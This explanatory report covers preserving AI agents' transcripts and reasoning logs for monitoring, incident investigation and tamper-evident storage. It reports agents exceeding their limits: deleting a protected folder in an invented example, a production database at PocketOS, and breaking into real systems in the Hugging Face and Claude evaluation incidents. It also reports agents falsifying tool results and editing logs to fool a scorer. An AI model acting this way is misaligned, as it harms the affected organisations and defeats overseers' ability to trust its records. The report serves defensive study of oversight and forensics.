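# Keeping AI agents' plan logs as evidence for later monitoring and incident investigation

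## What an agent's plan log is and why it is kept

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task by taking actions on a computer, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. The model produces only text. Software around the model, called scaffolding, executes any command in that text and adds the result to the model's input as text. The command is called a tool call, and the result is called a tool result. The model then generates more text, and the loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or the agent runs out of time or budget.

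Between tool calls, current models usually write some reasoning in ordinary words, such as what the goal is, what to try next and what the last result means. This text is the model's chain of thought. A developer can discard it when the run ends or store it with the run's other records. A transcript is the full record of a single run, including its instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and outputs.

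### Inside a transcript

Here is a short invented one, from a company that uses an agent to tidy up its files.

| Step | Kind of entry | Text | Part of the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Copy last year's order files to the backup server by 18:00. | Neither part |
| 2 | Reasoning | The orders take up 38 GB. I'll check that the server has room, then copy them. | Plan log |
| 3 | Tool call | Show free space and folder sizes on the backup server | Action record |
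| 4 | Tool result | 20 GB free. Largest folder: "legal-hold", 25 GB | Action record |
| 5 | Reasoning | Not enough room. The name "legal-hold" suggests that somebody needs this folder kept. I could ask, but then I'd miss 18:00. I'll delete it and copy the orders. | Plan log |
| 6 | Tool call | Delete the folder "legal-hold" | Action record |
| 7 | Tool result | Folder deleted | Action record |
| 8 | Tool call | Copy the order files to the backup server | Action record |
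| 9 | Tool result | All files copied | Action record |
| 10 | Output | Last year's orders are now on the backup server. | Action record |

The plan log is the part of the transcript in which the agent states its goals, subgoals and reasons in words. The action record shows only what the agent did and the results. A reader with only the action record learns that the agent deleted a folder and then used the space. The plan log also shows that the agent had recognized what the folder's name probably meant, and that it had considered asking someone but decided against it because of the deadline. The action record doesn't include that option because the agent never acted on it.

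Real transcripts are far longer. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed one with almost 1,900 actions and reasoning in between. The record can also cover more than a single model's text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the term "activity log" for a record of all of an agent's inputs and outputs, including those of the scaffolding's components, such as the filters that check inputs and outputs.

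A plan log contains what the model wrote, which may not include everything that shaped its actions. Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced an action, and Anthropic calls the chain of thought a useful but imperfect tool for the same reason. Step 5 is therefore good evidence that the model had received the information about the folder's name, but weaker evidence that the deadline was the deciding factor.

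### Three uses of the same text

The most urgent use is to block harm while the agent is still working. A monitor is a model or program that reads agent activity and flags what looks harmful or unauthorised. A monitor that read step 5 in time could stop step 6. The speed of this real-time monitoring varies considerably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment; it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses monitors that examine reasoning and actions, and its goal is for them to notify staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. An alert after 30 minutes would be too late to protect the "legal-hold" folder, but it could be early enough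 to stop an attack that unfolds over several days.

Suppose, though, that nothing blocked the deletion. Months later, someone at the company reads about agents elsewhere that destroyed protected files to free up space. The company can then check its old transcripts to see whether any of its own agents did that. This is a rescan, a search of stored transcripts with a monitor or a question that nobody applied when the agents ran. It comes too late to prevent the deletion, but it may reveal the loss while another copy still exists, and it can show how many other agents did the same thing.

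Unlike monitoring, an incident investigation starts when people already know that something went wrong. The company's lawyers look for the folder and find it gone, and investigators have to work out how and why. They need the details of one run more than the ability to search through thousands. If the agent mistook the folder for rubbish, clearer labels might fix the problem. They will do little if the agent recognised the warning and deleted the folder anyway, in which case the company should look at what its agents have permission to delete and at how the developer trained the model.

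Ezell and colleagues give a real example of an incident that can't be fully explained without this material. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused the model behind Copilot to reveal private information. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft addressed it, but the public advisories don't establish whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's requests or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need the detailed activity logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Copilot's defences to determine which explanation is right and whether the fix is adequate.

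### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, also took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on an inquiry with Redwood Research, reports that roughly 700 agents were involved in the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a storage service and broke into a customer's application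 running on Modal, a cloud company's platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before anyone had identified the attacker, reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

The other case consists of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, had built the test environments. In the earliest incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information. Anthropic disclosed this incident on 9 September. The other three date from April or later, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world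 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed them on 30 July. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data; in at least one of those runs it also deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application and cloud accounts.

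### Why the record has to outlast the run

Real-time monitoring needs the text only briefly, because a monitor could read each step, allow or block it, and then delete the text. Searching the text again later is possible only if it is kept. Anthropic found the Claude incidents by searching stored transcripts, and it identified the January incident in August, about seven months after it happened. It could not have relied on the victims to raise the alarm. Of the three organisations in the July disclosure, Anthropic had reached two by then, and neither had detected the intrusion. OpenAI also went back over old material once it knew what to look for, and it describes retrospective reviews of reasoning, actions and outputs that covered millions of past runs.

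If the transcript is missing, giving the agent the same task again can't reliably show what it did the first time, because a language model's output involves chance and small differences add up over hundreds of steps. In one case at Anthropic, the internal research model had called off its attack after recognising a real company's name. Investigators restarted the model from that point in the stored transcript and let it take up to ten further actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of the attempts. Someone who had only the reruns would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the model carried on in the original run. The experiment also depended on the transcript, because resampling, as researchers call this method, means restarting a model from a point in a stored transcript, often with one detail changed, to see what it does.

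### A plan that nobody wrote down

All of this assumes that the agent puts its plan into words. A language model works with large arrays of numbers, called its internal states, which it computes afresh as it produces each piece of text. When it writes out its reasoning, including any plan, it can read its own words back and build on them. But a model might instead hold a latent plan, one that exists in the numbers and is never written in words. In that case, the invented transcript would lose only steps 2 and 5, and the agent would still check the space, delete the folder, copy the orders and report success.

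An agent that plans in numbers rather than written text may be harder to catch in the act. Even if a monitor reading its actions, or perhaps the numbers themselves, blocked as much harm as one that reads written plans, accountability might still suffer. Accountability here means being able to establish, once a run is over, what an agent did and why, and who should answer for it.

There is a decent case that little would be lost by discarding plan logs, because the action record would still contain every command the agent issued, and the agent's written reasons can mislead. On the other hand, two monitors that catch the same number of problems also miss the same number, and the missed problems are the ones people end up investigating. A monitor also checks only for what its builders specified, whereas investigators can use a stored plan to answer questions that come up a year later.

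The 2026 incidents offer less direct evidence on this question than one might hope, because real-time monitoring was limited where things went wrong. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards, and OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding work rather than research runs. OpenAI now estimates that its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI built that system and made the estimate in hindsight, but if it is even roughly right, a monitor could have caught at the time some of what the transcripts later revealed. Answering the question means separating those findings from what investigators learned from the written plans and could not have learned from any alarm, however prompt.

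## Deciding what to record

Someone has to decide what an agent's software will save before anybody knows what the incident will be. But the questions people ask after an incident are fairly predictable, so it is better to choose records that would help answer them than to save whatever a logging tool collects by default.

| Question | Record that answers it | Easy to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent told? | The system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or operator), the user's request and later messages | Rules that the software adds from configuration files |
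| What did it see? | The complete input to the model at each step, including tool results, retrieved documents and memory | Text that the software cut or summarised to save space |
| What did it do? | The action record, with exact arguments and times | Failed calls, and calls by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) |
| On whose authority? | The account or credential behind each call, its permissions, and any approvals | The gap between the permissions someone meant to grant and the ones they granted |
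| Why? | The plan log, read against the other four records | Options the agent considered and dropped |

For the second question, it matters when the agent received information as well as what the information was. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how the developer Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's coding agent with Terraform, a tool that builds or destroys whole server setups from a description. Grigorev forgot to upload the file listing what already existed, so the agent created duplicates. He stopped it, asked it to identify the duplicates, then supplied the missing file, which also covered a second, live website. The agent followed the file and ran a "destroy" command that wiped both sites, including a database with two and a half years of records. The command would look reckless in a log that listed only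 commands, but it makes more sense if the log also shows what the file contained and when the agent received it.

A record of outcomes alone would leave out even more. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handled the same faulty trade record three times and chose to quarantine it each time. The agent also called the tool for escalating the case to a human in only one of those runs, but a log of final decisions would make all three look identical.

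### Telling the causes apart

"Why" is the hardest of the five questions, and Ezell and colleagues break it into hypotheses that particular records can test. Some causes are system factors, which come from how developers built the agent: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Others are contextual factors, which belong to the particular task, such as conflicting instructions, a tool with excessive access, or a web page with malicious text. The third kind is cognitive errors, in which the agent fails at observation, understanding, decision-making or carrying out an action. They use "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

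These distinctions matter in the case of the invented agent that deleted the "legal-hold" folder. The agent might have overlooked the folder's name, misunderstood it, or understood it but put the deadline first. It might also have meant to delete another folder and typed the wrong path. All four errors would leave the same delete command in the action record, and only the plan log contained evidence that the agent had put the deadline first.

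User prompts and outside information help investigators test contextual explanations, while scaffolding logs, system documentation and change logs help them test system explanations. Ezell and colleagues rate three parts of an activity log as useful for all three groups of causes: the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps. They also want information about tools that may be missing from a transcript, such as the state of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it, or how the agent gained access to an account.

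Under the framework, an incident report would include only redacted logs, the exact model and system version, and basic details of the tools. Developers would keep the complete activity logs in case investigators ask for them. In EchoLeak, the framework's one case study, public information was consistent with two explanations. That is decent evidence that records were missing, but it doesn't show that the full set of records would have determined which explanation was correct.

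*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) covers authority in more detail, drawing on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The list separates the tools an agent could use from those it did use, and the autonomy its designers allowed from the autonomy it exercised. For each tool call, it includes whether the agent acted with a user's permissions or under its own identity, and who started the chain of delegation. It also includes every read and write of the agent's memory, because an attacker can plant instructions there that take effect much later. All messages between agents are on the list too, because a fault can arise from an exchange in which each agent worked as designed.

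Pustozerova and colleagues include the authentication tokens the agent used in their list of what to log. A log that holds working tokens is itself a security risk, so it is safer to save an identifier for each token and a description of its permissions. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, prescribes no specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Their list is preliminary and based on expert judgement, and they leave open which items should be mandatory.

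### What one agent left on disk

These lists describe what people would like to have. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) looked at what an ordinary installation of OpenClaw actually leaves behind. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. It takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can run commands, control a browser and send emails.

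Gruber and Hilgert read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it stores its data. They then installed it on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time, and copied the whole disk after each. They compared consecutive copies to find which files each action had created, changed, renamed or deleted. They filtered out the operating system's background activity and checked the remaining files against the inputs they had given.

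Gruber and Hilgert sort the traces into five "planes". The reasoning and cognition plane covers the model's reasoning text. Identity and configuration covers the choice of model, the permissions and the files that define the agent's persona. Knowledge and recall covers the memory that builds up as the agent runs. Communication and I/O covers messages and channels, including what the user could see. Actions and effects covers tool calls and scheduled jobs. A single session transcript can contain traces from several planes, and Gruber and Hilgert found transcripts to be the richest source on the disk.

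Much could be recovered from OpenClaw's files. Its transcripts pair each tool call with its result, and backup copies of the configuration show roughly which settings applied at a given time. OpenClaw renames deleted session transcripts instead of erasing them, so those were recoverable too.

OpenClaw did not store the exact input it assembled for the model at each step, and it did not reliably record which tools were available. It also could not save the model's original reasoning in readable form, because providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version of the original. A company that deploys someone else's model may therefore believe it is keeping the plan log when it is keeping a summary of one. However, Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, comprehensive and useful.

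In the study, the same request also left different traces on different occasions. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks, so an investigator who finds no scheduled job can't conclude that the agent ignored the request. The study covers one version of one agent on one operating system, and it leaves out main memory and network traffic. But the problem is probably general, because it arises when a model chooses among several ways to do the same thing.

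### What disappears first

Some of these gaps are permanent, because the missing material existed only for a moment. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, adapt an old rule of digital forensics, which is to collect the most short-lived evidence first. Their order for AI systems, from most to least fleeting, is:

1. Memory on the AI chips, which holds the model's internal states.
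2. The assembled context window, meaning the complete text the model received for one response.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The working memory of the computer that runs the agent software.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The document collections that the agent searches.
7. Saved tool-call traces and the agent's own memory.
8. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced.
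9. The training data and the history of how developers built the model.

Investigators can't recover the first three items after an incident, so software has to record them as they occur. The second is the obvious one to start saving because it is ordinary text and shows what the agent saw.

The order is only a rough guide to any particular product. OpenClaw deletes log files (item 5) older than 24 hours, but depending on its settings, it can remove entries from its register of subagents (item 7) an hour after creating them. Anyone preparing for incidents should look up the deletion timers in their own software.

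Dehghantanha and Homayoun make the order of collection part of a larger process model, which divides an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. They set out what each phase can achieve at three levels of access. White-box access includes the weights and training data. Grey-box access includes logs, prompts and tool traces but not the model's internals, and black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and outward behaviour. In their hypothetical case, a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can trace this to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can reconstruct the path through its own systems with medium confidence. A regulator who sees only outputs can establish that the behaviour was harmful, but not whether it came from the model or its inputs.

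The company that first suffers the harm usually can't get the durable evidence at the bottom of the list, because the provider holds it. The company may also be unable to tell whether the model it examines is the one that caused the incident, because a provider can update a model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, configuration, retrieved data and serving conditions that produced it. They present their process as a scaffold that nobody has yet tested across real investigations.

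### Full transcripts or structured records

Saving everything produces a lot of text. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that raw logs follow no standard format and that a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Alternatively, the agent can fill in a form as it works.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a form for recording an agent's reasoning, called the Agent Execution Record. At each step the agent states its intent, what it observed in the result, and its inference about what to do next. The record also contains numbered versions of the plan, the chain of authority, and a final verdict with a confidence score, the steps that support it, and the alternatives the agent rejected. In the paper's example, an agent investigates why users can't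 connect to a database. It first checks that the database's network address works and rules out an address problem. At step 2 it finds that one server has stopped accepting connections, so it writes a second version of its plan, with a pointer to the step that prompted the change.

Structured fields help when someone has hundreds of runs to compare. A team can count how often its agent changes plan after an unexpected result, or see whether low confidence goes with wrong diagnoses. Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can reliably recover these fields afterwards. Two runs might contain the same check, one because the agent was working through a standard list and the other because an error message suggested it, and the free text might not show which was which.

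The weakness of fixed fields is that someone has to choose them before knowing what will matter. For the "legal-hold" deletion, "observation: not enough space; inference: free some up" would be a valid entry, but it would omit the folder's name and the fact that the agent thought of asking someone, both of which the lawyers would want to know. A later search of the logs for agents that ignored warnings would also miss this case.

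Some empirical evidence also supports keeping more. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) compared methods for finding the responsible agent and the decisive step in failures of multi-agent systems. In the best configuration, full traces, which include the inputs and context, improved accuracy by 76% over traces with only the agents' outputs. This is more direct evidence for keeping what agents saw than for keeping their reasoning.

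Vispute and Kadam estimate that their record takes 25 to 130 KB for a stylised ten-step investigation, compared with about 560 KB for a common checkpoint system. Each checkpoint repeats the entire history so far, while a transcript stores each step once, so the saving over a transcript would be smaller. At roughly four characters a token, even a 100,000-token run comes to only about 400 KB of plain text, so reading it is a bigger problem than storing it.

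It seems best to keep the transcript as the original and treat structured records as an index to it, because a team can't reconstruct the transcript from those records. If the team later wants different fields, it can extract them from the transcript, though imperfectly. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agents that follows this design. The recorder keeps the record of each run in plain files and can rebuild every database from them.

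An agent's own account should not be the only record of its actions. In Vispute and Kadam's deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. They propose three recorders that the agent can't alter, which separately log messages to its tools, shell commands and changes to files. A separate program then compares their records with the agent's account and scores how well they match. This can expose a false statement about an action, but it can't establish whether the agent's stated reason was the real one.

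### What a replay needs

People use "replay" to mean two different things, which need different records. The simpler one is playback, where software feeds the saved outputs back through the agent's code without calling the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. An engineer can play back the whole run, or run one part live. For example, if an agent has deleted a production file, the engineer can add a safety check to the deletion tool and see whether it blocks the recorded request.

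Chawla and Koul tested this on six small recorded failures, including a file deletion. Playback was identical across 20 repetitions, and recording added a median of 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 KB per recorded event. The agents took only three steps and used simulated models, so the test provides little evidence about long runs. The system also doesn't yet capture tool calls that run in parallel. If the new code leads the agent to make a call that the original run never made, playback has no saved result to return.

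Finding out what the model might have done under other conditions means running it again, as in resampling. That calls for a longer list:

- The exact model version, and the weights themselves if the developer is doing the saving. A company that rents access to a model can save only the version identifier and ask the provider to preserve the rest.
- The system prompt as the model received it. OpenClaw assembles its prompt from files that both the user and the agent can edit, so today's files may not reproduce last month's prompt.
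- The sampling settings, such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Even at a temperature of zero, outputs can differ between runs.
- The tool versions, the tool descriptions the model received, and the results the tools returned. A live database or website will probably give different answers later.
- The agent's memory at the start of the run and every change to it. A user's own edits won't appear in the transcript, so this takes periodic snapshots.
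- The logs of subagents, with links to the agent that started them. In OpenClaw's subagent transcripts, instructions from the main agent carry the label "user", and without the link an investigator could attribute them to a person.
- Context compactions, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary. Both the original text and the summary are needed, because an instruction near the top of the transcript may have dropped out of the model's input hours before the incident.
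- The version and settings of the scaffolding, and the order in which events happened. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) also saves which exchanges depended on which, since the order alone doesn't reveal this when several agents work at once.

Even if every item on the list is saved, a fresh run against a provider's changing model is a new experiment rather than a reproduction, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili says. The saved items make that experiment comparable with the original.

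### A checklist for a deleted database

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

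The public accounts differ on what the agent had been told. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes a task in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, where the agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it alone. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes a routine optimisation job in which the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". But Business Today also reprints the explanation the agent wrote when staff confronted it, which includes the words "you never asked me to delete anything".

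The agent wrote that explanation after the deletion, in answer to an accusation, so it is not a plan log and may be a plausible story rather than a report of the agent's earlier reasoning. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The same guess in reasoning saved from before the call would be much better evidence.

For a case like this one, the checklist could look as follows.

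| Save | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| The user's request and all later messages, word for word, with any rule files that the software added | Whether anyone asked the agent to clean up or delete anything |
| The full model input at each step before the deletion, including error messages, documentation and compactions | Whether the agent had any sign that the storage volume held production data, and whether its safety rules were still in the input |
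| The exact deletion call and the response, from both the agent's software and the cloud provider | What the call targeted, and whether any warning came back |
| The token's identifier, creator, intended purpose and actual permissions, and the place where the agent found it | Whether the agent got around a restriction or used access that someone had granted by mistake |
| The reasoning text from before the call, marked as original or summary | Whether the agent guessed, or recognised the danger and went ahead |
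| The layout of the storage and backups before the deletion | Why one call destroyed both |
| The model version, sampling settings, tool descriptions, memory and subagent logs | Whether the model does the same thing again, and whether a proposed fix prevents it |

Some of the information in the fourth row is already public. Techzine reports that the token was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions, and that the backups were on the same volume as the data. PocketOS and Railway could make repairs based on those two facts without knowing the agent's reasons. The rows on the model's input and reasoning matter more to Cursor and Anthropic, who have to work out whether the same agent would do this to another customer.

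No single company is likely to hold all seven rows. PocketOS would have the request and its own rule files, Railway the record of the call, Cursor the assembled input, and Anthropic the model and perhaps the original reasoning. After such an incident, the first step is to copy the agent's session before anyone questions the agent, because further conversation adds text and may trigger a compaction. The second is to ask the other three companies to preserve their parts before routine deletion removes them.

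## Protecting transcripts from alteration

Promptly copying an agent's session protects it from routine deletion but doesn't show anyone else that the copy is genuine. In the invented case of the "legal-hold" folder, an employee who gave the agent too much access might rewrite step 5 of the stored transcript so that the agent appears to have mistaken the folder for rubbish. An intruder who had used the agent to get into the company's systems would have a similar reason to edit the transcript.

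The company may also have a motive to alter or delete a transcript. If someone sues over the deleted documents, a transcript showing that the agent recognised the warning and went ahead would weaken the company's defence. Because the company runs the storage and employs the people who look after it, it could delete the file during a server migration and call that an accident, and nobody outside the company would know whether it was.

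An agent can also falsify its record during the run, for example by faking a command's output, so nobody needs to edit the transcript afterwards. The best-known protection, a tamper-evident log, works well against later edits, less well against an operator that loses its records, and hardly at all against an agent that falsifies them during the run.

### A hash chain with three entries

A tamper-evident log lets people detect when someone has changed it, though it doesn't prevent the change. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash.

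*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that allows or refuses agents' tool calls from a separate machine, sets out a typical chain. Each entry has a sequence number and contains the previous entry's hash. The software calculates the entry's own hash from that hash, the sequence number and the content. Here are steps 5 to 7 of the invented transcript, shortened, with made-up four-character hashes. *aiAuthZ* uses the SHA-256 function, which produces hashes of 64 characters.

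| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning: The name suggests that somebody needs this folder kept. I'll delete it. | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Tool call: Delete the folder "legal-hold" | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | Tool result: Folder deleted | b93a | 40d8 |

After entry 3, the company sends the latest hash, 40d8, to someone outside the company, who records the date. To verify the log later, an auditor recalculates every hash from entry 1 onward and compares the last one with the copy that person holds.

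Suppose an employee changes entry 1 to "This folder looks like rubbish. I'll delete it." The auditor now calculates e25f for that entry, but the log has 7c1e. If the employee has also replaced the hash, it won't match entry 2, which still has 7c1e as its previous hash. If the employee recalculates all three hashes, the chain will be consistent, but it will end in d7b4 instead of the deposited hash, 40d8. The deposited hash also lets the auditor detect the removal of entry 3, because the two remaining entries would pass every other check.

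*aiAuthZ* acknowledges that only an outside copy of the latest hash can expose a privileged user who rewrites the whole log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that even with an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes, outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator runs it. The company could send the hash to a timestamping service, a public log or, as in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a blockchain. It could also email the hash to a customer, as long as it can't change what is in the customer's inbox. The transcript stays private because the recipient gets only the hash, and a well-designed hash chain can still be verified after the company erases personal text. But the company can change new entries until it sends a hash that covers them, so sending hashes hourly offers far more protection than sending them monthly.

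### Merkle trees and forward-secure keys

With a simple chain, checking one entry against the deposited hash means recalculating everything that came after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains the method with four records, whose hashes are A, B, D and F. Hashing A and B together gives C, hashing D and F together gives G, and hashing C and G together gives H, the only hash that needs depositing.

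To prove that record 1 was in the log, the operator gives the auditor that record, B and G. The auditor calculates A from the record, C from A and B, and H from C and G, without seeing the other three records. For a log of a million records, the proof needs about 20 hashes. A company could use such a proof to show a court that a particular piece of reasoning was in the log on a given date, without revealing any other customer's transcripts.

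*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted the idea to growing logs whose keeper may be dishonest. Auditors challenge the keeper to prove that a given event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before. The system handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second, which would be ample for most companies' agents.

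Forward-secure keys protect existing entries if an intruder takes over the logging machine between two deposits. Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces the technique to Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, who published it in 1999. The machine uses a secret key to calculate a code for each entry, then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives at entry 500 can't work out the earlier keys or forge the codes for the first 499 entries. A trusted party that holds the starting key can check all of those codes. The intruder can still write anything from entry 500 onwards, and an operator that kept the starting key could forge every entry.

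### When the entry was false to begin with

A matching hash shows that an entry hasn't changed since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the software recorded everything that happened.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the scaffolding of the coding agent aider, then made the scaffolding write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, which was correct because nobody had changed the entries after the scaffolding wrote them.

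Ordinary software can unintentionally leave gaps in transcripts. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent had dropped calls for this reason or because it rejected a call's arguments, even though the saved records looked complete.

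Careful reading does not reliably reveal alterations to such records. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and human readers whether anyone had altered them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

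Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that no reader could solve the problem completely. Suppose an agent sends two emails with permission and logs both. If it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out, the log is identical, so nobody can tell from the log alone which happened. Signatures, hash chains and deposited hashes don't help, because they apply to the same two entries in either case. Zhao uses this to prove that such a log can never establish that every action had permission, although a single unauthorised action can disprove that claim.

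*Agent Flight Recorder* states that its system protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it. Buyers may easily miss this distinction. Zhao points out that a draft Internet Engineering Task Force standard requires AI agents' audit records to be tamper-evident, and advises anyone offered "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent doesn't write.

### Falsified tool records at OpenAI

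In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 (about 7%) of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined from the Hugging Face attack. In these calls, the transcript didn't match what had happened on the machine. All of the cases they found appeared to be small tests. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents had found a way to work out the string without breaking in. OpenAI wasn't using an automated scorer that read transcripts, but the agents believed it was, and that the scorer would disqualify them for getting the string that way. This belief gave them a reason to want transcripts they could control.

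At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. METR considers this an underestimate because its classifier applied the criterion narrowly. Looser counts that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer came to about 50%.

Whenever the agents gave a reason for manipulating transcripts, it was to fool the scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from humans. A search for agents that planned to doctor their chain of thought to fool the scorer found none. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's efforts to avoid training on chains of thought may have left the agents unconcerned about scorers reading their reasoning.

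After the "SPOOFTEST" result, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the spoof had worked and that the real output hadn't come back. The action record for that step was false, and the plan log showed why. With only the action record, investigators would have had a strange result that might have been a software fault. But the plan log was reliable here partly because the agents saw no need to falsify it. Agents that expected people to read their reasoning might behave differently.

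The figure of 96 is a minimum. An earlier search for deception had missed all the falsified tool calls, and the search METR then designed to find them also missed some, including one by the agent that had set up the message board where the agents coordinated. METR thinks this is mostly because the falsification was complicated and hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model doing the searching, to follow.

METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but can't rule it out. Its main argument against such falsification is that simple tests are far from tampering that erases its own traces, so it would expect to see some attempts in between. This is reasonable, but a search that missed some of the tests could also have missed better attempts.

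OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's examples, which come from transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may mean that no agent managed to edit the log itself, and METR also saw no agent succeed in changing earlier entries. In that case, the log accurately recorded false tool results, and a hash chain would have verified it. Alternatively, the graders and monitors may use different logs from the ones METR received. Neither report shows which explanation is correct, but anyone designing a logging system should assume that agents can falsify tool results.

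### Recording from outside the agent's reach

The OpenAI agents found logs of their actions inside their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they ran, and some edited or deleted those logs. This did not affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI had collected those through a separate mechanism. The agents generally understood that the sandbox logs probably weren't the ones that mattered, but some tried to alter them anyway in case it helped.

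The recorder should run somewhere the agent can't reach, and the agent's account should not have permission to write to or delete from the stored log. Separating staff roles also helps. If the people who run the agents can't delete logs, and the people who manage the logs don't run agents, a cover-up needs at least two people. Some storage services can also lock files so that nobody can change them for a set time.

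It can be hard to know how separate a recorder must be from agents to keep them from altering transcripts. According to OpenAI, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July, and by 19 July agents had administrator rights over a cluster of OpenAI's computers. Agents might have been able to tamper with a recorder on any of those machines. METR investigated events up to 13 July and can't rule out that agents edited transcripts after that date.

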